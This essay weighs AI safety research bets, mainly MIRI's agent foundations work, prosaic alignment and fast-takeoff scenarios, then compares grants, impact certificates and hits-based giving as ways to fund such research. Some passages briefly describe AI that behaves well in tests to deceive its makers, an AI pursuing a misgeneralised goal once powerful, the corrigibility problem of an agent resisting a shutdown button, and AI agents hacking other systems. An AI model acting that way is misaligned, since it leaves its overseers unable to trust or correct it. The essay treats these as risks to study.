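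Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI, asked Ngo to count the benefits as carefully as the harm. Marks thinks current models could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't, and that people can often read their reasoning in ordinary language. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of it down to luck. Neither can compare these models with equally capable ones built without alignment researchers. According to another comment, one study found that scores on about half of its safety benchmarks, including those for matching human preferences, correlated closely with models' general capabilities. That fits Ngo's view that safety and capabilities work overlap, but it can't show who caused the progress or when it would otherwise have come.

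Based on the public evidence, alignment researchers as a group likely made useful chatbots arrive sooner, and RLHF was probably part of the reason. It remains unclear how much sooner they arrived and whether the world is worse off as a result.

### Side effects

Research also has effects that nobody funded it to have, such as training people, spreading ideas and sometimes leading to new companies. In one case, a safety team trained someone who then helped a rival catch up. In Ngo's account, when Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he knew that OpenAI had much larger models than it had released, although he couldn't say so openly. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, credits Irving's arrival with tipping the balance at DeepMind towards language models.

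An ex post score should include side effects, whether or not anyone intended them. For example, if a grant for AI theory leads to a company that makes AI more dangerous, the score should count that danger. But a judgment of the funder's decision should count a side effect only if the funder could have foreseen it, and should weight it by the probability that the evidence supported at the time.

Many side effects are foreseeable in general even if the details aren't. A funder who trains fifty people in machine learning can't know which of them will start a company, but should expect some to work on capabilities. Such side effects can change the funding decision. A helpful by-product worth 0.05 points in a slow takeoff lowered project A's threshold from 18% to about 14%. A harmful one of the same size raises it to about 22%, so the funder's 20% is too low.

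Large projects have dozens of side effects, so a defender can usually find a good one and a critic a bad one. Reviewers can guard against this by asking whether they would have counted the same type of effect if it had turned out the other way. If the backers of A claim credit for a student who later did excellent safety work, they should also accept blame for one who sped up a dangerous project. They should then compare A with B, which would have trained its own students.

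Companies are the hardest to score, because a company depends on the later choices of many people. If a grant, two founders and an investor were all necessary to a company, each would have a counterfactual impact equal to the company's whole effect, but a Shapley value of only a quarter of it. A historian who wants to know what difference the grant made should use the counterfactual impact. Someone comparing the grant-maker's record with other people's should use the Shapley value, because crediting all four with the whole effect would count it four times.

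Work that people decide not to do leaves no visible effects. In a comment on Ngo's post, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled a retreat in early 2023 where members discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem. They published none of these ideas and continued their theoretical research. Kulveit says that they got almost no credit for this, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Judging this restraint also requires estimating what would have happened without it. If others found the same ideas within six months, the group's silence delayed them by six months at most. Another commenter, who had urged the research group EleutherAI not to publicise a similar technique, was no longer sure that doing so had made any difference.

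## The bet on agent foundations, judged both ways

MIRI's work on agent foundations is probably the best-documented long shot in AI safety. Its staff wrote down their plans, published a long argument with their critics and later said which of their efforts they thought had failed. Outsiders also assessed the work years before anyone could know how AI would develop, so hindsight can't have affected their verdicts.

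### What MIRI set out to do

Early in 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and moved most of its effort into mathematics. MIRI (2013) wanted to lay the groundwork for a "Friendly AI", which could keep improving itself without losing humane values. Some obstacles were already mathematical problems. For example, an AI that reasons by formal proof has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. Others, such as working out what people would value on reflection, were still philosophical. MIRI hoped to turn these into mathematics too, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information.

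A little evidence suggested that this could work. In November 2012, a workshop of four people found a loophole in Tarski's theorem, which limits how a formal language can describe its own truth. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft of one result within hours. Further workshops would cost only about $5,000 each. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) later reported more confidence in this direction and promised to invest more in it.

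Soares and Fallenstein thought theory had to come first, and their agenda used chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal program that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers a way to judge their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an ideal agent before anyone built a very capable one.

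Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. How ambitious it is depends on the theory's purpose. The theory may only need to make researchers less confused, so that they can foresee and fix problems in AI that other people build, or it may need to be precise enough to use in building a safe agent. The second aim is much harder, and MIRI's staff didn't all have the same aim.

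### How much depended on a fast takeoff

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed their strategy with three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the head of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

Yudkowsky said that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, because civilisation could learn from them. But he thought the most dangerous problems would appear only after a self-improving AI went "foom", his word for a very fast takeoff. He also had little hope that handing a set of results to a careless AI project 30 years later would work, because the builders would have to share MIRI's concern from the start and design the whole system around it.

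Muehlhauser's reasons depended less on takeoff speed. He thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably a mass of machine learning and narrow algorithms, very different from what MIRI was studying. He supported the mathematics partly for two reasons that also apply in a slow takeoff: nobody else was likely to do it, and it attracted very able people who might then think about strategy as well.

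Soares and Fallenstein expected their research to help whether superhuman AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. But their argument required that people couldn't learn enough by watching AI systems fail. A fast takeoff would keep people from learning enough, but so would AI that behaved well in tests to deceive its makers, even if it developed slowly. Fast takeoff was central to Yudkowsky's case for the research, but it was only one of several conditions under which the published agenda could prove important.

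The critics' main alternative was to wait. In a summary that all five participants approved, MIRI (2014) recorded Karnofsky's view that many of the hardest problems would be best solved later, with the help of more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might not be time by then, and that AI able to help that much might not be safe.

One of MIRI's own research fellows put numbers on Karnofsky's side of this argument. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems working 1,200 times as fast should be able to do it in under a month. Fifty people would do 2,500 years of work in 50 years, and 100 such systems would do 10,000 years of work in a month. Another participant in the discussion objected that the systems might be far better at making AI more capable than at the philosophy that safety requires. If they could do both, doing the theory early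 would only produce the results sooner, perhaps by very little.

### The odds MIRI gave itself

MIRI never stated its chance of success clearly. A 2013 forum post, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, asked what basis Yudkowsky and others had for claiming "medium" odds. Yudkowsky considered such questions wasted effort and a trap, since any honest answer would make him look arrogant. Someone at MIRI later wrote that its odds of making the first human-level designs easy to align were not "stellar" but were above 1%. The same person was content to call probabilities such as 1% or 10% medium-sized, at least compared with the chance of winning a lottery.

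It is hard to hold anyone to a forecast that could mean either 1% or 10%. If the work fails, a 1% forecast gets a logarithmic score of −0.01 bits and a 10% forecast gets −0.15 bits, so failure would hardly distinguish them. But a donor would care a great deal about a tenfold difference in the chance of success.

The research fellow who favoured leaving the problem to fast AI systems thought 10% was much too high, but still considered MIRI worth having. Governments had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, which pose a danger of roughly one in 100 million per year. By that standard, even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI would easily justify MIRI's budget. This is a good reply to the objection that long odds alone made the work foolish. It doesn't show that MIRI was the best use of the money, because other safety research would pass the same test.

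### What outsiders thought at the time

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) says that there were twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside the organisation, and calls their comments very valuable. Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts on MIRI's research methods before the reviews, so he could not have tailored them to the criticism.

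Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the theory would do little for safety compared with other technical work. It compared the papers to what a clever graduate student could produce in one to three years without a supervisor, but still made a grant. A donor who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics thought this was unfair and would have compared the papers to the work of some of the most talented of those students. The donor suspected that the reviewers had looked mainly at MIRI's solutions, although stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it.

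Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave a fuller assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to the first very advanced AI systems at about 25%. He knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone find or fix a fault in a real AI system.

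Dewey then supposed that the theory became highly mature. He thought it would have about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he allowed for that other research. He was 75% confident that other work looked more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people approve of.

Few AI researchers had become advocates for the theory, and Dewey counted this against it too. He was careful about this evidence because MIRI's decision theory also had few advocates among philosophers, yet the few he knew had studied it seriously thought it an important advance. Soares replied that basic theory, such as Shannon's and Alan Turing's, had often proved useful to engineers. He also warned that small early choices can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose a way to mark where a piece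 of text ends, and that choice still causes security flaws.

Despite his 10% estimate, Dewey wanted the programme to continue at about its existing size, because few others would do the work if MIRI stopped. He was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar argument from 2017, that MIRI's research was useful because it relied on assumptions "that other groups are not exploring".

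Donors had a further reason to give to MIRI, which was that it needed money more than other safety research did. The donor who defended MIRI's papers wasn't convinced by its agenda, or by anyone else's. But MIRI had recently missed a funding target, while other safety research had enough money and was short of people. The donor guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone deciding where to give money rather than where to work. According to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI had raised the $625,000 it needed for the next year's growth plans by the end of 2017.

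### What came of it

The clearest success was *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements. The prices are the probabilities, and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This largely answered one of the questions on the 2014 agenda, at least in theory, but the algorithm is far too slow to use.

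Work on *embedded agency* concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, so they can't hold a complete model of it and other things in the world can alter them. This work has mostly produced new ways to pose the problem. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) picks out two frameworks. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive instead of assume. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world.

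MIRI made less progress on *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Soares and Fallenstein described a toy version of the problem, in which the goal is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. They had only a partial solution and called a formal definition "elusive". By 2017, though, researchers at CHAI, a centre for AI safety research, were also publishing papers on the problem.

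In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new, mostly unpublished programme that sought a practical way to build alignable AI without *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks. In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

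The failure is some evidence about agent foundations, because the same leaders chose both programmes, and both rested on the assumption that safe AI would need foundations that ordinary machine learning lacked. Soares also said the work had been moving too slowly for the time left, which was a problem for agent foundations too. But the failure did not settle whether agent foundations was a good bet, and MIRI later explained that it had not cut back that older line of work.

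In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organisation expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and it now campaigns for a halt to the development of more capable AI. It could still believe that the theory can work but not soon enough, since a halt would give researchers more time.

### Failed, or barely tried

In 2026 Richard Ngo's essays on the history of alignment research restarted the argument. One of the earliest contributors to agent foundations commented that the subject has little to do with the AI that companies are now developing, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another reader doubted that there could be good theories of intelligence like those in physics, because it is too complicated and the simplifying assumptions would have to be absurd.

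Ngo replied that motion must have looked just as messy before Newton, and life before Darwin. He thinks agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims for scientific understanding that deep. Someone else pointed out that only a few people had come close to attempting such a theory, while a vast number had worked on improving neural networks. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in total in 2020, across all kinds of research.

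The attempt was small, so its failure is only weak evidence about the approach. Suppose a small team has a 10% chance of producing a usable theory within a decade if the approach is sound, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Someone who initially thought the approach was 50% likely to be sound should still think it 48% likely after a decade without success.

This is a poor defence of the bet, however, because MIRI's supporters knew how small the team was. If the theory needed a thousand researchers, they should have given the work a very low chance of success, *q*, unless they expected it to attract the other 990. Dewey thought the work was unusually bad at attracting researchers, for the same reason he doubted its value.

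Critics and defenders also disagree about what would have followed if the theory had worked. Ngo credits MIRI with a plan that could fail safely, since its first step was mathematics, which did little harm when it stalled. One critic replies that the plan, as MIRI described it around 2013, later called for a small team, possibly including one philosopher, to build a self-improving AI. Muehlhauser doubted that MIRI would build most of such an AI itself. But a fair estimate of the bet's value in 2013 would still have been lowered for the risk that a group with a promising but partly wrong theory might try to build one.

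### Scoring the premises

The bet required several things to be true, and some have held up better than others. The table shows how each is judged by the own-belief, evidence and critics' standards, and where it stands as of December 2026.

| Premise | MIRI's belief | Evidence at the time | Critics | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will have too little time to learn from AI's failures | Yudkowsky: yes | Plausible, unproven | Doubtful, but possible | Open |
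| Commercial AI will stay well below human-level concepts until a sudden jump | Yudkowsky: yes | Already weak | Rejected | False |
| Nobody can align superhuman AI built from poorly understood methods | Probably true | Arguable | Probably false | Open |
| Useful theory can mature before such AI arrives | Possible | Few precedents | Unlikely | Not met, with little time left |
| Developers will use the theory | Only if they care from the start | Little sign of it | About 25% that it applies to their systems | Not met |

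The second premise was the weakest even at the time. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky had an older style of network in mind, but he also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. That expectation was a mistake by the evidence standard. MIRI's published agenda didn't depend on this premise, however. Soares and Fallenstein allowed that people might reach superintelligence with poorly understood methods, and argued that they would then probably be unable to align it.

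Without that premise, the bet easily passes the own-belief standard. By the evidence standard, a small programme was defensible, because nobody had shown that trial and error would be enough and hardly anyone else was preparing in case it wasn't. The case for making this theory the main hope of AI safety was much weaker, since it needed all the remaining premises in the table to be true.

More surprisingly, the bet also passes the critics' standard as a use of money. Dewey's 10% assumed that the theory had matured. If the chance of that was also 10%, his overall figure would have been about 1%, close to the lower bound that MIRI gave for itself. Dewey still supported the work at its existing size, and rival projects could not easily absorb more money at the time. Those projects were short of people, however, so a researcher who could have worked on them had a weaker case for choosing MIRI.

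Judged after the fact, the bet has not achieved its main aim. Leading developers build their models by machine learning, without basing them on a theory of ideal agents. The work did produce logical induction, train some researchers and give the field concepts such as corrigibility. How much difference this made depends on how soon others would have done the same, and we can't tell that from the record. MIRI's approach could still prove to have been necessary if the methods developers chose instead fail on superhuman AI, though MIRI would have identified the problem without supplying a solution.

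### Why a fast takeoff would not be enough

If takeoff is fast, that will support Yudkowsky's reason for making MIRI's bet, and many people will say that the bet succeeded. But the work will be useful only if the theory is ready, applies to the AI that companies have built, and reaches people willing to use it.

The theory needed decades of development before AI became dangerous, and it was most valuable if takeoff was then fast. But a fast takeoff is probably more likely if timelines are short, as Forethought expects, so the scenario in which the theory is most valuable also tends to arrive before the theory is finished.

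Suppose there was a 30% chance that the theory would be ready before very capable AI arrived. Suppose also that takeoff had a 10% chance of being fast if AI arrived after the theory was ready, and a 30% chance if AI arrived before. The overall chance of a fast takeoff was then 24% (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3), but the chance of a fast takeoff with the theory ready was only 3%. The theory would therefore come too late in seven out of eight fast takeoffs. If developers would use a finished theory half the time, and it would work in half of those cases, the research would succeed in about 3% of fast takeoffs.

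A fast takeoff in 2027 would therefore probably make the bet resemble the case of Williams's painter who reaches Tahiti and paints nothing good. Supporters could fairly answer that MIRI ran out of time, which is partly bad luck, but the research was always in a race with AI development, so that risk belonged in the original estimate of *q*.

Unfinished theory could still matter because AI systems might complete it during the takeoff, much as Karnofsky and the MIRI research fellow imagined. Soares and Fallenstein argued that it is risky to hand over a task before understanding exactly what the task is. Early work that taught people which questions to give those systems, and how to recognise a bad answer, could be valuable even if it had solved very little. To credit MIRI with this, supporters would have to show that the people directing the AI systems used its questions.

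### The same test for prosaic alignment

Prosaic alignment has done much better so far. It depended on very capable AI coming from methods like current ones, which has largely happened, and on those methods responding to training on human judgments, which they have. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications.

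A dispute from 2013 shows how much this evidence can establish. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy while it can do no more than make them smile, but covers the world in smiling faces once it becomes powerful enough. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference between happiness and smiles. In his view, the programmers would have misunderstood the AI's goal, because they had seen it act only in situations where the wrong goal and the right one led to the same behaviour.

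Yudkowsky also explained why he expected values to be more fragile than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can notice them, but it gets no such feedback when its goals are wrong. Today's language models understand a great deal about what people value, which would have surprised many people in 2013. That doesn't settle his point, which was about whether an AI will act on this understanding once it has options that nobody could test.

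Christiano answered, in a passage Dewey quoted in 2017, that an AI needs only a rough idea of what people want to know that they would object to being killed or manipulated. He argued that an AI that starts roughly right will ask for guidance and so improve. This seems a fair description of how current models behave most of the time. We don't yet know whether it holds for AI that can outwit its supervisors, and current models are not a direct test.

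Dewey gave three reasons for not being more than 75% confident in this family of methods. Learned reasoning might be much harder to keep aligned in systems far more capable than people, some part of MIRI's theory might be necessary, and there might be problems nobody had thought of. Nine years of progress haven't removed any of these reasons. Developers have also departed from the method he described, which was to train AI to reason in steps that people approve of. Much of the training of recent models instead rewards correct final answers.

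| Premise of prosaic alignment | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Very capable AI will come from methods like current ones | Largely confirmed |
| Training on human judgments will make such AI more useful and better behaved | Confirmed for current models |
| The methods, improved step by step, will work on superhuman AI | Open |
| The improvements will come in time | Open, and doubtful if takeoff is fast |

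On the evidence available in 2017, prosaic alignment was the stronger bet, because its first two premises were already likely and its researchers could learn from real systems. Companies use its methods, but that isn't enough to call it a full success, because they would use them anyway to make products that customers like. Their use is therefore weak evidence about the third premise. Ngo similarly separates the prediction behind prosaic alignment, which he accepts has come true, from the research strategy. He thinks this year's incidents of AI agents hacking other systems make it odd to call technical safety surprisingly good.

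*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and is not on course to finish in time, even though language models have made its author more optimistic. So prosaic alignment, like the theory, has a deadline. Its researchers improve their methods by finding faults in one generation of models and correcting them in the next. If takeoff compresses several generations into a few months, they may have to rely on AI for much of the correcting.

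A fast takeoff could therefore make both bets fail, because it could come before the theory is usable and leave too little time for trial and error. The failure of one bet also doesn't mean the other will succeed. *My research agenda and work* observes that each approach makes assumptions about what kind of AI people will need to align. Its author is preparing for language models with additional abilities modelled on human thought, which fall between the two sets of assumptions. If that type of AI arrives, current training methods might not be enough to align it, and a theory of ideal agents might not describe it.

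## Funding by reasoning and funding by results

MIRI's donors paid for agent foundations research before anyone could know whether the theory would work. They could instead have offered the money to the first team to produce a usable theory. A funder who gives a *grant* pays before the work is done and has to judge the reasoning behind the plan, while a funder who offers a *prize* pays for a result and has to judge what the work achieved.

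A grant-maker who judges proposals by their reasoning may back a weak plan from a persuasive applicant, or turn down a good plan that is hard to explain. Paying only for results builds in outcome bias, because a researcher who guesses luckily gets the full prize while one whose well-judged project fails gets nothing. It may still work well if it attracts people who are good at picking projects. But few researchers can work for years unpaid, so someone has to cover their costs until the result is known.

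### How to pay for results

With *retroactive funding*, a funder looks for work that has already done good and pays for it, without necessarily having announced a contest. *Impact certificates*, which Christiano proposed in November 2014 according to *Certificate of impact*, add a way to buy and sell the credit for such work. *Impact Markets*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains how investors could then cover the early costs:

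1. A founder who needs $1 million to rid Senegal of malaria sells shares in the project's impact.
2. Investors who expect the project to succeed buy the shares, and the founder does the work.
3. If malaria disappears, a foundation decides that this was worth $5 million and buys the shares at that price.
4. If the project fails, nobody buys the shares and the investors lose their money.

The foundation only has to recognise success, which is often easier than predicting it, and it may also save money. Suppose one in four such projects succeeds and the foundation can't tell in advance which will. It would spend an average of $4 million on grants for each success. An investor who picks winners half the time would spend only $2 million, so both sides gain if the foundation buys the successful project for $3 million.

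Payment by results works less well for bets on takeoff. Investors would have to trust that a foundation will still want to pay in ten or twenty years. Investors in project A, which has a one-in-fifty chance of a breakthrough, would be paid only after a fast takeoff, when money might no longer matter to them. Success may also be a disaster that doesn't happen, which is hard to recognise. If a funder pays for something easy to count, such as $500 for each person a project trains, the founder has a reason to train each person as little as possible. Payment by results is better suited to a nearer product that experts can check, such as a proof or a testing tool.

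### Harm that costs the investors nothing

Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. Its expected value is −5, so nobody should start it. But a funder who pays for benefits and can't charge for harms will pay 10 half the time and nothing the other half, or 5 on average. If the project costs less than that, investors can expect to profit from it even though it does more harm than good on average.

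*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that this can happen even if everyone agrees the project is bad. Certificates in a project that ends in disaster are worth nothing, the same as certificates in a project that had no effect. Sceptics can't correct the price by betting against it. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well, and its certificates would then sell for $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today. Anyone who bets that they are worth less will lose money on average.

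Careful funders can't solve the problem by refusing to buy certificates, because the price depends on whoever will pay the most. Grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one willing funder. But a grant-maker has to believe in the plan, whereas an investor in certificates only has to believe that the project might turn out well.

AI safety seems especially prone to this problem. A project can speed up dangerous AI while producing something useful, and people still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm. In a comment on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a designer of such markets expected current designs to make the alignment problem worse. AI progress consists largely of knowledge and software that anyone can use, which is the kind of good these markets reward.

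### Capping the reward

The main proposed fix is to cap what a project is paid at its expected value before its outcome is known. The project with an expected value of −5 would then earn nothing even if it turned out well, so investors would have no reason to back it. The table compares this cap with two other rules. The last project in the table is the long-shot version of A, which has a one-in-fifty chance of cutting risk by 10 points.

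| Possible results | Expected value | Average payment for results alone | Average payment with the cap | Average payment if any project with positive expected value earns its full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of +10 or −20 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of +10 or −8 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Certain +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One-in-fifty chance of +10, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

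Taken literally, the cap removes nearly all the reward for long shots. A would earn 0.2 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so on average its backers would receive only a fiftieth of what it was worth. The rule in the last column is fair to A, but investors would still prefer the gamble worth 1 to the safe project worth 4.

A funder could avoid both errors by paying each successful project its expected value divided by its chance of success. A would then earn 10 for succeeding, and the gamble worth 1 would earn 2. But the funder would need to know how likely each project had been to succeed and how much harm it might have done. Grant-makers have to estimate the same things, and payment by results was supposed to make those estimates unnecessary. *Impact Markets* accepts that this payment rule weakens the case for certificates, but suggests that spotting a plan's possible harms may be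 easier than predicting whether it will work.

The funder would also make these estimates after learning that the project had succeeded. Fischhoff's students roughly doubled the odds they gave an outcome once they had learned that it happened. A reviewer who did the same for the project with an even chance of +10 or −20 would put its chance of success at two in three, and its expected value at 0 instead of −5. Any larger error would make the project look worth rewarding. Investors who expect reviewers to make that error can profit by backing such projects at the start.

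Commenters on *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* suggested making founders pay for harm. Founders could leave a deposit, which they would lose if the project turned out badly. In the example above, the deposit would have to exceed 10 to outweigh the average payment of 5. Or founders could buy insurance that pays for any harm, and the insurers would have to estimate the risk in advance. Either scheme could work for moderate harms, but no deposit would cover an AI catastrophe, and there might be no survivors to receive an insurance payment.

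A team building such a market replied that ordinary businesses and prize contests already reward people for risky projects, and that anyone with money can pay for results they like. They thought abandoning certificates over these risks was as misguided as giving up self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. Their argument is fair for small trials with well-informed buyers, but less convincing for work that could change how dangerous AI becomes.

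### How well reviewers predict results

Science funders have compared reviewers' scores with what the research later produced. Most of the evidence is about medicine and biology, and it measures success by publications, citations and patents.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), a review of this evidence, describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Grants that scored one standard deviation worse than average had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that scores within this group were weak predictors of productivity, although the best 2% did stand out. Given two grants from this group, the more productive one would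 have the better score only about 54% of the time. Reviewers therefore seem able to recognise a few excellent proposals and many poor ones, but the NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff somewhere between the top 10% and 20%, where their scores help least.

The choice of reviewers also affects which proposals win funding. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites an Australian study of 2,705 applications, 620 of which were funded. In a simulation that varied the reviewers, 59% of the winners sometimes lost. Discussion among reviewers may not help much. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after meeting agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

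A 2018 review of 105 studies, which the same paper cites, concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work. The evidence looks somewhat worse than it is, partly because researchers usually see results only for funded proposals, which are more alike than the full set. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that reviewers agree more when a study includes the whole range of applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* observes that some disagreement is also useful, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things.

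I know of no similar test for AI safety grants. Reviewers would probably be worse at predicting a project's effect on a future catastrophe than at predicting citations, which they can at least learn from. So it would be unwise to trust a panel's narrow preference for one project over another, although the panel might still be right to reject a much worse one. Investors in certificates would face the same difficulty, and risking their own money doesn't guarantee better predictions.

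### Hits-based giving

If reviewers tend to reject unusual ideas, a funder may want to tolerate more failure. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It also did not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written justification, because the best opportunities might have none of these.

This is a good defence of project A, but a funder could use it to excuse any failure. If most grants are expected to fail, a failed grant is not evidence of a mistake, and an unconvincing explanation may only mean that the idea was ahead of its time. The essay tries to distinguish this approach from arrogance by asking funders to admit uncertainty, study the objections and behave honestly. These requirements are sensible, but a funder can meet all of them and still choose badly.

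A funder who makes many grants can be tested even if no single grant is a fair test. If each grant has a 10% chance of a large success, 30 independent failures in a row would happen only 4% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance, even 100 independent failures in a row would happen more than a third of the time. Grants that all depend on a fast takeoff count as little more than one test, because their outcomes are not independent.

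Peter Hurford worried that hits-based giving might do no better than choosing at random, and proposed such a test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* One version would add up the largest successes of the ten biggest foundations between 1975 and 2000 and divide them by everything those foundations had spent. Another would have people rank grants without knowing who had funded them. Hurford offered $1,500, later $2,000, for the work, but the project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants.

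A funder's successes are easy to find but hard to interpret without its full record. *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists early support for David Baker's work on protein design, which later won a Nobel Prize, alongside disappointments such as funding for malaria research that has not yet saved lives. Including disappointments is more candid than listing only successes, but readers still can't work out how often the funder succeeds. Coefficient Giving now says it won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, which should at least make failures easier to recognise.

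The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on risks such as those from AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked for public evidence of what 23 of its grants had achieved after at least two years. Eleven had done at least as well as expected, six had done worse, and six had left too little information to tell. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Both readings are possible because nobody had said beforehand what the rate should be. The result would have been reassuring if the fund had predicted 35%, but a reason to change how it chose grants if it had predicted 70%.

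The comparison with venture capital, which supporters of hits-based giving often make, also leaves out harm. As *hits or misses based giving* observes, when a technology start-up fails, its investors may lose their money, but little other harm follows. A failed AI project can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible result before making a grant, and a hits-based funder of AI research needs to do the same.

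### Whether to react to early results

*Playing in the dark*, a 2026 essay, argues that people trying to make AI go well should pay much less attention to how things seem to be going. It compares the task to poker, where a strong professional has an edge of perhaps 5% of the money wagered and luck can hide that edge for around 100,000 hands, but humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once. The essay also warns that AI benchmarks could mislead in the way that casualty figures and kill ratios did in the Vietnam War, when American officials watched them improve while losing the war. It recommends holding a varied set of bets, including some that look unpromising, and not moving money in response to noisy early results.

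The warning about measures is sound, as the changing grades for *AI 2027* suggest, but even a weak signal can be worth acting on. Suppose project A needs two equal payments, one now and one in three years, and its work has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding if takeoff is fast. As in an earlier example, the chance that no other research group uses the team's methods within three years is 30% if the team would succeed and 90% if it would fail.

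A funder who makes both payments to A, whether or not it meets the deadline, can expect 0.20 points of risk reduction. A funder who gives the second payment to B whenever A misses the deadline can expect about 0.22 points, 0.14 from A and 0.08 from B. The second funder does better despite abandoning three in ten of the teams that would have succeeded. Venture capitalists have similar chances to stop funding a company, because they usually invest in several rounds.

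Spreading money over several bets can do more good than funding one if the first dollars given to each project do more good than the last. If half of each budget would buy 70% of the benefit, splitting the money equally between A and B would give about 0.27 points, more than either project alone. But if A is worth nothing half-finished, the same split gives only 0.09. Uncertainty about the probability of fast takeoff alone doesn't justify a split. A funder who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 30% still gets the highest expected benefit from A.

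The essay is more persuasive about the field as a whole. If every funder reads the same forecasts and reacts to the same surprising demonstration, they will crowd into the same work and neglect the rest. Some ideas that most people dismiss will then deserve more money than they get. But being unpopular doesn't make an idea promising, because most of the strange ideas that failed were unpopular too.

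### What to write down when making a grant

Some funders already record forecasts with their grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff could add predictions to each grant recommendation, with a probability, a deadline and a space for the result. They had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them. They averaged 0.217 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They were fairly well calibrated, except that things they called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though this is based on just eight predictions.

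These scores are useful but limited. The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and often spent only seconds or minutes on each. Many predictions were about whether a grantee would hire staff or reach a milestone, which is some evidence about *q* but very little about takeoff. About half had a horizon of two years or less.

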